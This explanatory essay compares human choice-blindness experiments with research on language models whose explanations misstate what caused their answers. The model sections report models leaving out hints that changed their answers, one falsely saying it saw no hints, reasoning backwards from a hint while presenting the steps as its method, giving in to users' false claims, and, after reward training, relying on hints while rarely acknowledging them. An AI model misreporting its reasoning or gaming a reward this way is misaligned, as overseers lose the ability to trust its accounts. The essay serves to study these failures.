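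The researchers then tested moral and political opinions. Shortly before a Swedish general election, they asked people to rate their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 9, including one that a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. They then secretly reversed two of the statements and left the ratings unchanged, so that people who had agreed with a claim now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. The experimenter summed up each altered opinion ("So you do agree that...") and asked for an explanation.

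When the statements were general moral principles, people caught about a third of the reversals at once and later said they had noticed another 8%. When the statements concerned current issues, they caught nearly half. Overall, 69% of people accepted at least one of their two reversed opinions. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at catching the reversals, and people missed 31% of the reversals even when they had given the most extreme rating possible.

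Accepting a reversed opinion as your own is easier to excuse than accepting a swapped face. Some people who sensed that something was wrong concluded that they must have misread the survey statement the first time, which is reasonable when the sentence is long. Misreading can't explain why someone who remembers a photograph of a blonde woman would accept one of a dark-haired woman.

### Noticing the swap and saying nothing

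Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had confirmed that the results were not explained by participants noticing a swap and keeping quiet, perhaps out of politeness. Participants had several chances to speak up in the interviews, and many were surprised, or even refused to believe it, when the researchers revealed the trick.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people notice the swap but don't say so. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the one they had not chosen on 8 of 30 trials. They looked at the picture for five seconds before explaining their choice. They pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, the participants identified 84%, with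 few false alarms.

Ten participants never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices. Afterwards, all ten said they had noticed it, nine said they had thought it was part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for a picture they hadn't chosen. If those eight were right about themselves, they were playing along rather than confabulating, because they didn't believe what they said. The participant who praised dark hair might have been playing along too. The hair could not have caused the choice, but the participant may never have thought it did.

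The memory test probably exaggerates how many swaps people noticed at the time. Once people know about the trick, they can infer a swap if they remember explaining one picture in a pair but now prefer the other. They may also claim to have noticed a swap to avoid seeming foolish. Grassi and colleagues have better evidence from participants' pupils, which widened more after swapped pictures than after unswapped ones, even when the participants didn't mention a swap. Hindsight can't explain this, but participants may have reacted differently to a swapped picture without knowing it was the wrong one.

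The two experiments also differed in ways that could explain much of the gap between them. Johansson's participants saw three swaps done by sleight of hand, while Grassi's saw eight on a computer screen. People who have noticed one swap start to look for more, and they more readily suspect a computer error than a card that changed on its way across a table. Yet Johansson and colleagues also let people pick out the swapped faces afterwards and still found few detections. Noticing a swap without mentioning it therefore seems common in some versions of the experiment and much rarer in others.

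Age may also matter. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents pointed out only about 10% of swaps at the time but more than half in retrospect. Younger children choosing between toys pointed out about half at the time, and the total barely rose in retrospect. Perhaps children are quicker to say that an adult has given them the wrong toy, though the difference may also be due to the two groups doing different tasks.

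Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, gave 80 participants an easy way to object, a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face". People hardly ever pressed it when they received the face they had chosen, but they also accepted 77% of swapped faces. On some trials, the researchers made the mouse cursor veer towards the wrong card, which then turned over to reveal the face the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time and were very confident that they preferred the other one.

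Politeness can't explain this, because a polite participant would have accepted the face. So would anyone who compared it with a clear memory of the one they had wanted. The participants seem to have relied on the cursor instead, reasoning that a card they hadn't meant to select couldn't show the face they preferred. Vogel also found that people miss some swaps even when told to look for them. So although some missed swaps are ones people noticed but didn't report, people do lose track of what they chose.

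### How strong the first choice was

People may lose track of their choice mainly when they hardly cared which option they got. One of Grassi's participants said of a pair of pictures, "It was a 50:50 decision." Participants in that experiment were more likely to point out a swap when they had been confident in their choice. Making the two faces less alike did not help people notice the swap in Johansson's original experiment, but they may still have had little preference between them, since two very different faces can be equally attractive.

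Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure the strength of a choice while people were making it. Thirty people looked at overlaid images of a face and a spiral and chose which to attend to. The images pulsed alternately, so a computer could estimate from electrical activity at the scalp which one the person was attending to. The computer then displayed its estimate on three quarters of trials and the other image on the rest. Participants, who knew the display could be false, reported which image they had been attending to and how confident they were.

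People's reports matched the computer's estimate 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. False feedback misled people more when the brain signal behind their choice was weak and noisy. It also reversed the usual link between confidence and accuracy, with reports matching the estimate 46% of the time when people were confident and 66% when they weren't. The researchers concluded that people rely on outside cues when they have little internal evidence of what they chose, and that they can then be confidently wrong.

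The finding about confidence depends heavily on the computer's accuracy in identifying the right image, which was only about 78% in training. Suppose the computer mistakenly decided that someone was attending to the spiral, then displayed the face as "false" feedback. The person would confidently and correctly say they had been attending to the face, but the researchers would count this as a confident confabulation.

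Computer errors could be common. Even after true feedback, 29% of reports disagreed with the computer, compared with 43% after false feedback, so replacing true feedback with false changed the outcome on only about 14 trials in 100. Rebouillat and colleagues found that the signal was no weaker when the computer made mistakes in practice trials. This makes computer error a less likely explanation for why weak signals went with wrong reports, but it doesn't establish that the confident people were wrong. Participants also reported only what they had attended to, not why, so the experiment is about how people identify a choice rather than how they explain it.

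Paying closer attention to a choice can make swaps much easier to catch. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but after some choices an interviewer guided the participant through a detailed description of how they had just chosen. With this help, people detected about 80% of swaps. The researchers concluded that people can become aware of how they decide if someone helps them attend to it.

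The result is good evidence that people can keep track of a choice when they make an effort, but weaker evidence that they know what caused it. To detect a swap, a participant only has to remember which face they chose, and several minutes of talking about a face would help anyone remember it. Someone could recognise the swap at once and still be wrong about what had attracted them to the face they chose.

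### Coming to prefer the wrong face

People who defend a swapped choice may come to agree with their own defence. When Hall and Johansson asked participants to choose between the same faces again, those who had accepted the wrong face tended to choose it. Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice experiments doesn't apply here in its usual form, because people's original preferences should favour the face they first chose.

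But another kind of selection could produce the same result. People who miss a swap may have had little preference to begin with, and would often choose differently the second time even without a trick. The effect is also less clear in some studies. In the experiment by Vogel and colleagues, when the cursor had caused people to reject the face they wanted, they were less likely to choose it later. After ordinary swaps, the shift was small and not statistically significant.

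Strandberg, Johansson and colleagues provided stronger evidence in a 2018 experiment on political attitudes. They asked people to rate statements, such as that all elementary school pupils should get free homework help. They then altered some people's answers, so that someone who had strongly agreed appeared to have strongly agreed that no pupils should get such help. People accepted about half of these false answers as their own. One group only had to acknowledge the answer, while another had to explain it. Both groups' attitudes moved towards the false answer and were still different a week later, but the shift was much larger among those who had given reasons.

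Weak initial opinions can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since people in both had accepted an answer they never gave. Explaining the answer seems to have strengthened the new attitude, much as writing reasons changed some women's choice of poster. A woman who argued that free homework help wastes money might still believe it a week later, and by then it could be her real reason for opposing the policy. But she couldn't name the false survey answer as the source of her new attitude, even though her memory is normal.

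### Wrong about the choice, or about how it changed

Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argue that these later preferences should change how we understand choice blindness. The usual interpretation, which they call choice error, is that people are mistaken about what they chose and give reasons for a preference they don't have. The alternative, choice change, is that the trick gives people a new preference. They report it correctly, but don't realise that it is new or know what produced it.

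Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett give three reasons for taking choice change seriously. First, if someone sincerely says she prefers a jam and can say why, her choice of a different one a moment ago isn't enough to show that she is wrong, because people change their minds. Second, people's later choices often match the preference they defended, which is hard to explain if they never had it. Third, psychologists have found in many other settings that small changes in a situation can alter what people do. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett don't claim that choice change explains every case, and they find it most convincing for moral and political opinions.

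The argument works better for what people say they like than for what they say they did. "I prefer the dark-haired woman" might be true by the time the participant says it. But the participant, unlike the shoppers with the stockings, is mistaken about which option they chose, so "I chose her because she had dark hair" is false on either interpretation.

The later preferences also don't show what someone preferred when they started to explain. A participant could first be wrong about which face they chose, then invent a reason, and come to like the face because of that reason. The political experiment is consistent with this, since people who gave reasons changed their attitudes more than those who only acknowledged the false answer. But those who only acknowledged it changed too, so believing that one has made a choice may cause some of the shift. To separate the two interpretations, researchers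 could give participants the wrong face, then show them both faces again and ask which they prefer now, before asking for any reasons. Participants who pick the original face have not changed their minds, so any reasons they then give for the other face are for a preference they do not have.

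## Language models that misstate what drove an answer

An experimenter who swaps a photograph can catch a false reason, but doesn't learn what made the participant prefer the first face. With a language model, the experimenter can often learn both that the stated reason is false and what caused the answer. The model answers a question, then answers it again in a new conversation with one sentence added to the prompt (the text it receives). Nothing carries over from the first conversation, so if the answer changes, the added sentence is probably the cause. An answer can also change by chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random, but the experimenter can repeat the question or switch the randomness off. Healthy people would remember the first round, so researchers usually have to compare groups of them instead.

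### Hints that models don't mention

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this approach by adding biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or a pattern in the position of the correct answers in worked examples. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically shifted models' answers to a set of hard reasoning tasks, and that the models' chains of thought did not mention them. The result resembles that of the stocking study, in which no shopper mentioned the stockings' position.

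In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others metadata or a visual pattern indicated one. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that acknowledged it, so lack of space can't explain the omissions.

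Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. In some cases, the training made a model rely more on hints to earn the reward, and it then acknowledged them less than 2% of the time. The reward depends on the final answer, so a model can earn it in full whether or not its explanation is faithful.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. The hints changed 10,276 of the 35,856 answers given with a hint. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, did so in 89.9%, the highest. So the low figures from 2025 don't describe language models in general. A model's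 family and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

These percentages also depend on how the cases are scored. Young found that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For answers suggested by the user, some of the scoring methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Methods can disagree because a response may mention the hint without stating that it made any difference. For example, a model might write that the user thinks the answer is C and that it will check for itself, then arrive at C.

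The same ambiguity affects a comparison between the chain of thought and the final answer. Searching for key words, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same gap. Young takes the gap to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But a key word shows only that the model referred to the hint, and a final answer may leave the hint out because the user asked only for an answer.

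Models may also be more likely to mention a hint when it is harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps the model comments on harmful hints because they conflict with the rest of its reasoning, while helpful ones fit in with it.

In all of these tests, the hint was still in the model's context when it explained its answer, so it could have quoted the hint word for word. An amnesic patient, by contrast, has lost the experience that produced a preference. The model was more like the shoppers, who could see where each pair of stockings lay but didn't count the position as a cause.

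### Leaving out a cause or inventing a reason

A model that doesn't mention a hint hasn't necessarily invented anything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, while *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues the opposite.

Suppose a model would have chosen B, but the user suggests C. The model then considers C more carefully, finds a good argument for it and answers C. Its chain of thought gives the argument but doesn't mention the user's suggestion. The argument did lead to the answer, though the model wouldn't have looked for it without the suggestion. This explanation is incomplete in the same way as that of the man who refuses mussels because their texture now disgusts him. Claude's 25% therefore doesn't mean that it invented its reasons the other 75% of the time.

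*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that models in Anthropic's hint study sometimes went beyond omitting a hint they had used and wrote that they could see no hints in the question. That statement about the prompt was false, but the reasons the model then gave could still have contributed to its answer.

Looking inside a model gives better evidence of invention. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers identified patterns of internal activity that stand for particular concepts, then changed them to see the effect. When they asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a pattern for Texas. Replacing it with the pattern for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that Claude had used Texas as an intermediate step.

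The researchers then looked for the steps that Claude described when it did mathematics. For the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. But when they asked for the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily work out, it sometimes described a calculation they could find no trace of. When they also gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that number, then presented those steps as how it had reached the answer.

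The missing calculation is weaker evidence than the backward reasoning. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so Claude could have done a calculation that the researchers couldn't see. In the case of the backward reasoning, they found a different process from the one Claude described.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same research found a mismatch in a much simpler task that involved no hint. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other determines its last digit. If the first gives a number in the low or middle nineties and the second gives 5, because 6 + 9 = 15, the answer has to be 95.

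When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method children learn at school, adding the 6 and the 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It could learn to explain addition from people's written explanations, which use the school method, but it had to develop its own way of adding because its training texts did not describe how to do a sum internally.

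Anthropic's suggestion resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves using shared beliefs about causes. A model trained on human writing has learned many of these beliefs. If it uses them to explain itself, its explanations should be right when it does something the way people say they do it, and wrong when it has developed its own method. Someone who knew nothing about the model's internals could then predict its explanation from what people usually say.

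The addition example fits this account but doesn't show that it holds for other explanations. Claude might also have taken the question as a request for a way to check the sum, as when a teacher asks a pupil to show the working. Swati, the shopper, did something similar when she gave a good reason without claiming it was the cause. The researchers could have asked Claude to distinguish how it would teach the sum from how it had just done it.

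### Which attribute decided the choice

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied choices that have no correct answer and involve giving up one good thing for another. They asked language models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, and neither was better on all of them. The model had to pick an option and name the attribute that mattered most to that choice.

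To find out what mattered, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute across 400 pairs, then tested the estimates on 100 new pairs. They varied the order of the options and attributes and asked each question several times. They counted low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, and subtracted option B's level from option A's to get a difference, *d*, for each attribute. Their formula for the probability *p* that the model chooses A is

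ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*d*₁ + β₂*d*₂ + β₃*d*₃ + β₄*d*₄

Each β after the first is the weight of one attribute, and β₀ allows for a general tendency to choose A. An attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by its difference. The attribute that best explains the choice is the one that contributes most towards the option the formula predicts.

The following example uses two invented pairs of levels and sets β₀ to zero. Its weights are in roughly the proportions that Freedman and Toni found when the model Ministral-3-14B chose software.

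| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | medium | low | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Capability | high | low | +2 | 1.1 | +2.2 |
| Maintainability | low | high | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Ease of adoption | medium | medium | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.1, so the model should choose A about 89% of the time. Capability contributes most. If the model chooses A and its explanation names reliability as the most important attribute, the explanation is wrong for this choice, even though reliability has the largest weight in general. Setting capability to medium for both options would reduce the total to −0.1, and the model's choices would be almost evenly split. Doing the same to reliability would reduce the total only to 0.6, and the model would still choose A about 65% of the time.

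Across four families of models, the formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new pairs. Models named the attribute that best explained their choice only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano choosing software without extended reasoning to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini choosing policies with extended reasoning. But the models weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced one of a drug's attributes with the thickness of the border on its label, models almost never called that thickness decisive.

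The 61% figure somewhat understates how well the models explained themselves. In about a fifth of cases, the formula predicted the option the model rejected, and Freedman and Toni then compared the model's answer with the best reason for choosing that rejected option. A model that named the true reason for its own choice would usually fail this comparison. If all the matches came from choices the formula predicted correctly, the match rate for those choices was about 76% (61.0 ÷ 80.4).

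Some of the remaining mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed similar amounts to the choice. When Freedman and Toni used the option that the model had actually chosen, models named a different attribute from the top contributor 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest. The rate was 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart, so the models were usually right when one attribute clearly dominated.

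The formula only estimates what drives the choices, so a mismatch could mean that the formula is wrong. To check this, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the model and the formula disagreed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the formula picked changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. The formula was more often right about what mattered, but the attributes that models named sometimes mattered too.

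Freedman and Toni also ran something close to Nisbett and Wilson's observer test. They showed the options to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. Its top-scoring attribute, counting only attributes on which the options differed, matched the formula 61.3% of the time. Making the choice therefore gave the models no overall advantage in explaining it. This differs slightly from a comparison with an outsider because both answers came from the same weights, so any knowledge a model has of its own tendencies would be available in both conversations.

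### What would have changed the answer

Another way to explain a decision is to say what would have changed it. When the shoppers denied that position had affected their choice, they implied that they would have chosen the same stockings from a rearranged row. Nobody could go back and test that claim on the same shopper, but a researcher can test a language model's claim by making the change and asking again in a new conversation.

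In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models in this way. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had two to four features, such as age and blood pressure. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every combination of feature values in the dataset, so they knew exactly where its answer changed from yes to no. They then asked the model to alter a case so that the model would have made the opposite prediction.

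Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 has heart disease, but would change its answer if the reading were 118 or lower. If the model claims that a reading of 80 would have changed its answer, it is right but not very helpful, because a much smaller drop would have been enough. It would be wrong to claim that 125 was low enough, since it would still predict heart disease at that reading.

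The models usually made the first mistake when the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction. Their changes almost always worked but were much larger than necessary. To make a cheap house expensive, OpenAI's o3 often raised everything to the maximum, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Anyone could suggest this without knowing how o3 judges houses. On average, the models found the smallest working change less than 3% of the time.

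When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to make the second mistake. In the income task, the share of changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the smallest effective change only about 15% of the time across the three tasks.

Unstable predictions can't explain most of these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed changes still failed under every wording. Among the seven models tested, all now old, the more capable ones did no better overall. The models seem to have been much better at identifying what generally makes a house expensive than at identifying the point where their own predictions changed.

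### Telling a model it chose the other one

The tests described so far do not change the model's answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the choice blindness experiments to test both people and models. Both chose between two chatbot replies, the kind of comparison that developers use to train models on human preferences.

Fifty people made the comparisons online. On 200 trials, the page where they explained their choice showed them the reply they had rejected, and they noticed only 9% of the time. One person chose a reply that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, then was shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet. The person praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited a detail that appeared only in the rejected reply.

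Wu then had 15 models choose a reply and explain why. In the next message, the experimenter calmly thanked each model for choosing the other reply and asked what made it better. Nine models accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 had criticised one reply as vague and repetitive, but when told that it had preferred that reply, it described the reply as focused and clear.

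Most of the models did far better than the people, but the models could read their original choice and explanation in the context, whereas the people had to remember theirs. Wu therefore repeated the test with only the letter of the chosen reply in the context. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Without their explanations, four models did significantly worse, one did better, and six still caught nearly every false claim.

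A model that accepts the claim about its earlier choice may simply be agreeing with the user. In another condition, the experimenter correctly said which reply the model had chosen but pressed it to change its mind. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Grassi and colleagues raised a weaker form of this doubt about people who notice a swap and play along. The experimenter's question also assumed that the other reply was better, so a model could have answered by listing that reply's strengths without accepting the claim that it had chosen it.

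Models are more likely to keep an answer when the prompt says it is their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with its first answer when that answer was visible, but this tendency disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. In that case, the model switched answers 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

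### A secret choice that never happened

A model can also explain a choice it never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When they later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten.

The model had not yet chosen an option when it received the instruction. Up to that point, every run had the same text in its context and therefore the same internal state, whether it would later produce "3" or "7". The runs diverged only when the model answered and the computer picked a word at random according to the model's probabilities. The model's explanation then fitted whichever option it had named.

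If the model gives a reason for secretly choosing 7 over 3, it is explaining a choice it never made. The reason might still describe something real, such as a general tendency that makes 7 more likely than 3. But it can't explain why this run produced 7 when an identical run produced 3.

The researchers also put a specific secret choice and a reason for it in the context before questioning the model, which then gave both correctly. The model needed a record to draw on, and an instruction to choose secretly did not create one. So the earlier result doesn't show that models can't keep a secret or explain a choice correctly.

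### Putting a word in the model's mouth

A model may also get information about what it meant to say from the internal activity that came before its answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, the models usually said it was an accident.

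The researchers had also isolated patterns of internal activity that represent particular concepts, including bread. In some trials, they went back and added the bread pattern to the model's activity before the word "bread" appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 could then accept the word as intentional, and it made up an explanation for why bread had come to mind. The model seemed to recognise that this explanation was bizarre, and withdrew it. In another example, it confidently gave a plausible explanation.

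Adding the pattern after the word had appeared, while the researchers were asking about it, did not have a similar effect. The models could still copy out the original sentence, so the pattern hadn't just replaced the text they were reading. The researchers concluded that the models check their earlier activity for signs that they had intended the word. But copying the sentence correctly doesn't rule out another possibility, that the pattern made the sentence seem more related to bread and the model then judged "bread" a reasonable reply.

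This experiment comes close to meeting the four-part test. The researchers planted the cause, the model had no record of this, and it gave a different explanation for the word. Its claim that it had meant to say "bread" could be partly true, because the added pattern may have given it a tendency to say the word, but it invented the explanation of where that tendency came from. Sincerity is harder to establish, although the model withdrew a bizarre explanation, which suggests that it wasn't just agreeing with whatever the question implied.

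People in the choice blindness experiments usually accepted the wrong face without anyone interfering with their brains, while the models usually rejected the wrong word. But a random word is much easier to reject than a face that the person found almost as attractive as the one they chose. It would be fairer to insert the word that the model was second most likely to say. The closest human parallel to the model experiment is the one by Vogel and colleagues, in which a veering cursor led participants to reject the face they had wanted. In both of these, a false sign of intention changed what people or models accepted as their own.

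The ability is unreliable even in the models that have it. In a related test, the researchers added a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Even under the best conditions, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates, with no false alarms. Detection was strongest when a model was playing the assistant role it learned in later training, so they attribute the ability mostly to that training.

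A model's denial is also weak evidence that it has no information. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, although its internal activity contained clear signs that it had detected one. These signs faded in the last stages of processing before its answer. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The prompt can therefore determine whether a model reports a cause it has registered.

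## Language models trained into a preference and asked to explain it

In the tests where models didn't mention a hint, the hint was still in their context. If researchers fine-tune a model to have a preference and ask about it in a new conversation, the context contains no such record of where the preference came from. The model is then in much the same position as Boswell, who preferred an experimenter he didn't recall meeting.

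An experimenter can ask a model trained into a preference what it prefers, how it acquired that preference, and why it made a particular choice. These questions need separate tests because a model can answer one correctly and get another wrong.

### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can say what they prefer. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices that never used the word "risk", then asked the models to describe themselves. An example might offer $50 for certain or a one-in-ten chance of $500, and give the gamble as the answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report that models trained to seek or avoid risk could describe their new tendency with significant accuracy. Macar and colleagues mention a related case in which a model trained on insecure code could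 state, "The code I write is insecure."

The models can't have been repeating a description they had read, because the examples contained only choices and nothing in the context hinted at the tendency. A general habit of claiming to be bold can't explain the results either, since the training pushed some models towards risk and others away from it.

Plunkett and colleagues point out that this leaves two explanations. The models may have some access to their own tendencies. Alternatively, the training that made a model choose gambles may also have made it more likely to describe itself with words such as "bold", in which case the description would be accurate even though the model hadn't examined its own tendencies.

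A very small change to a model is enough to produce these self-descriptions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity reproduced the full effect. One pattern might shift both a bet and a self-description in the same direction, much as a good mood affects both what people do and how they describe themselves. A cheerful man who calls himself cheerful is right, and his mood is part of why he says so, but he may not know what caused the mood.

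Self-descriptions can also change when further training changes the behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on data that makes a model broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than both the original and the repaired models did. This is better evidence of self-awareness than a single accurate description, but a model that has learned to give nasty answers may also give a nasty answer about itself. Asking it to rate other models would help show whether the training had changed its ratings in general, since it would then rate them as more harmful too.

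### How much each feature counted

Plunkett and colleagues had models state how much each feature of the options had counted in their choices. This is closer to asking for a reason than having a model call itself risk-seeking, which doesn't explain any particular choice. The researchers gave each of 100 characters one kind of decision, so that Macbeth always chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute, and the character chose the option with the higher weighted score. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, showing the options and the choice but never the weights.

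The following example uses three attributes instead of five, and all its numbers are invented.

| Attribute | Range | Flat A | Flat B | Hidden weight | Accurate report | Inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (m²) | 30–130 | 110 | 50 | −40 | −30 | 80 |
| Ceiling height (m) | 2–4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Walk to shops (minutes) | 0–20 | 4 | 16 | −20 | −25 | −70 |

To score a flat, rescale each value so that the bottom of its range is 0 and the top is 1, multiply it by the weight, and add up the results:

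Flat A: 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × (−20) = −16

Flat B: 0.2 × (−40) + 0.6 × 100 + 0.8 × (−20) = 36

So Macbeth chooses flat B, though most people would probably prefer flat A, which is bigger and closer to the shops. The accurate report gets every weight roughly right. The inaccurate one describes what people usually want from a flat, and its weights would give flat A a score of 62 and flat B a score of −4.

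A wrong report can still fit the choice. For example, a report that only ceiling height mattered would also predict flat B. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had each model make 50 new choices for each character, estimated the weights behind those choices, and compared them with the average of ten reports. Each choice and each report came from a separate conversation, so the model couldn't infer its weights from its past choices.

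The models had learned the preferences well. The weights behind their choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats and refrigerators can't explain the accuracy of the reports. But at a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²), so a report about any one attribute could be far off.

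The researchers then fine-tuned the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

This training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not planted. When the models chose for 100 new characters, they had to rely on their existing ideas of what such a person would like. The correlation between their reports and the weights behind these choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement extends beyond weighing attributes.

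Some of the gain may come from learning how to answer. Suppose a model's choices imply a weight of −60 for noise, but it reports +60 because noise matters a lot. It already has most of the information and only needs to learn that a minus sign means dislike. Examples with many negative weights would teach it that.

Whether these reports are about the model itself is also debatable. The model might have learned "Macbeth likes high ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth, then used that fact both to choose for him and to describe him. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. They allow that fine-tuning the models to use the weights may, as a side effect, have given them a tendency to report those weights.

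### Choosing well before reporting well

A model can have a well-established preference and still describe it badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and tested them during training. After 1,000 steps, the weights behind the largest model's choices correlated with the hidden weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights behind its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

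Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports did not become accurate. For two of the sizes, the correlation ended up negative, so the reports tended to point the wrong way. The researchers can't explain this.

Where a preference sits inside the model seems to affect how accurately the model reports it. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effect of fine-tuning from some layers at a time and found that the preference lay five or six layers earlier in the model that reported well. They suspect that a preference in a late layer can still affect a choice but comes too late to reach the parts of the model that put things into words. To test this, they took a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately and let fine-tuning change only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and its reports became much more accurate.

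The researchers also tested whether choices and accurate reports have a common cause. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same character, but only one could report accurately. For each model, they measured how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 means identical patterns.

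This suggests that accurate reports depend more on whatever drives the choice. However, the researchers built all the accurate reporters from the later stage of training and all the others from the earlier stage, so the extra training could explain some of the difference. The two groups' scores also overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model with an accurate report and a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which Bortolotti's definition also allows.

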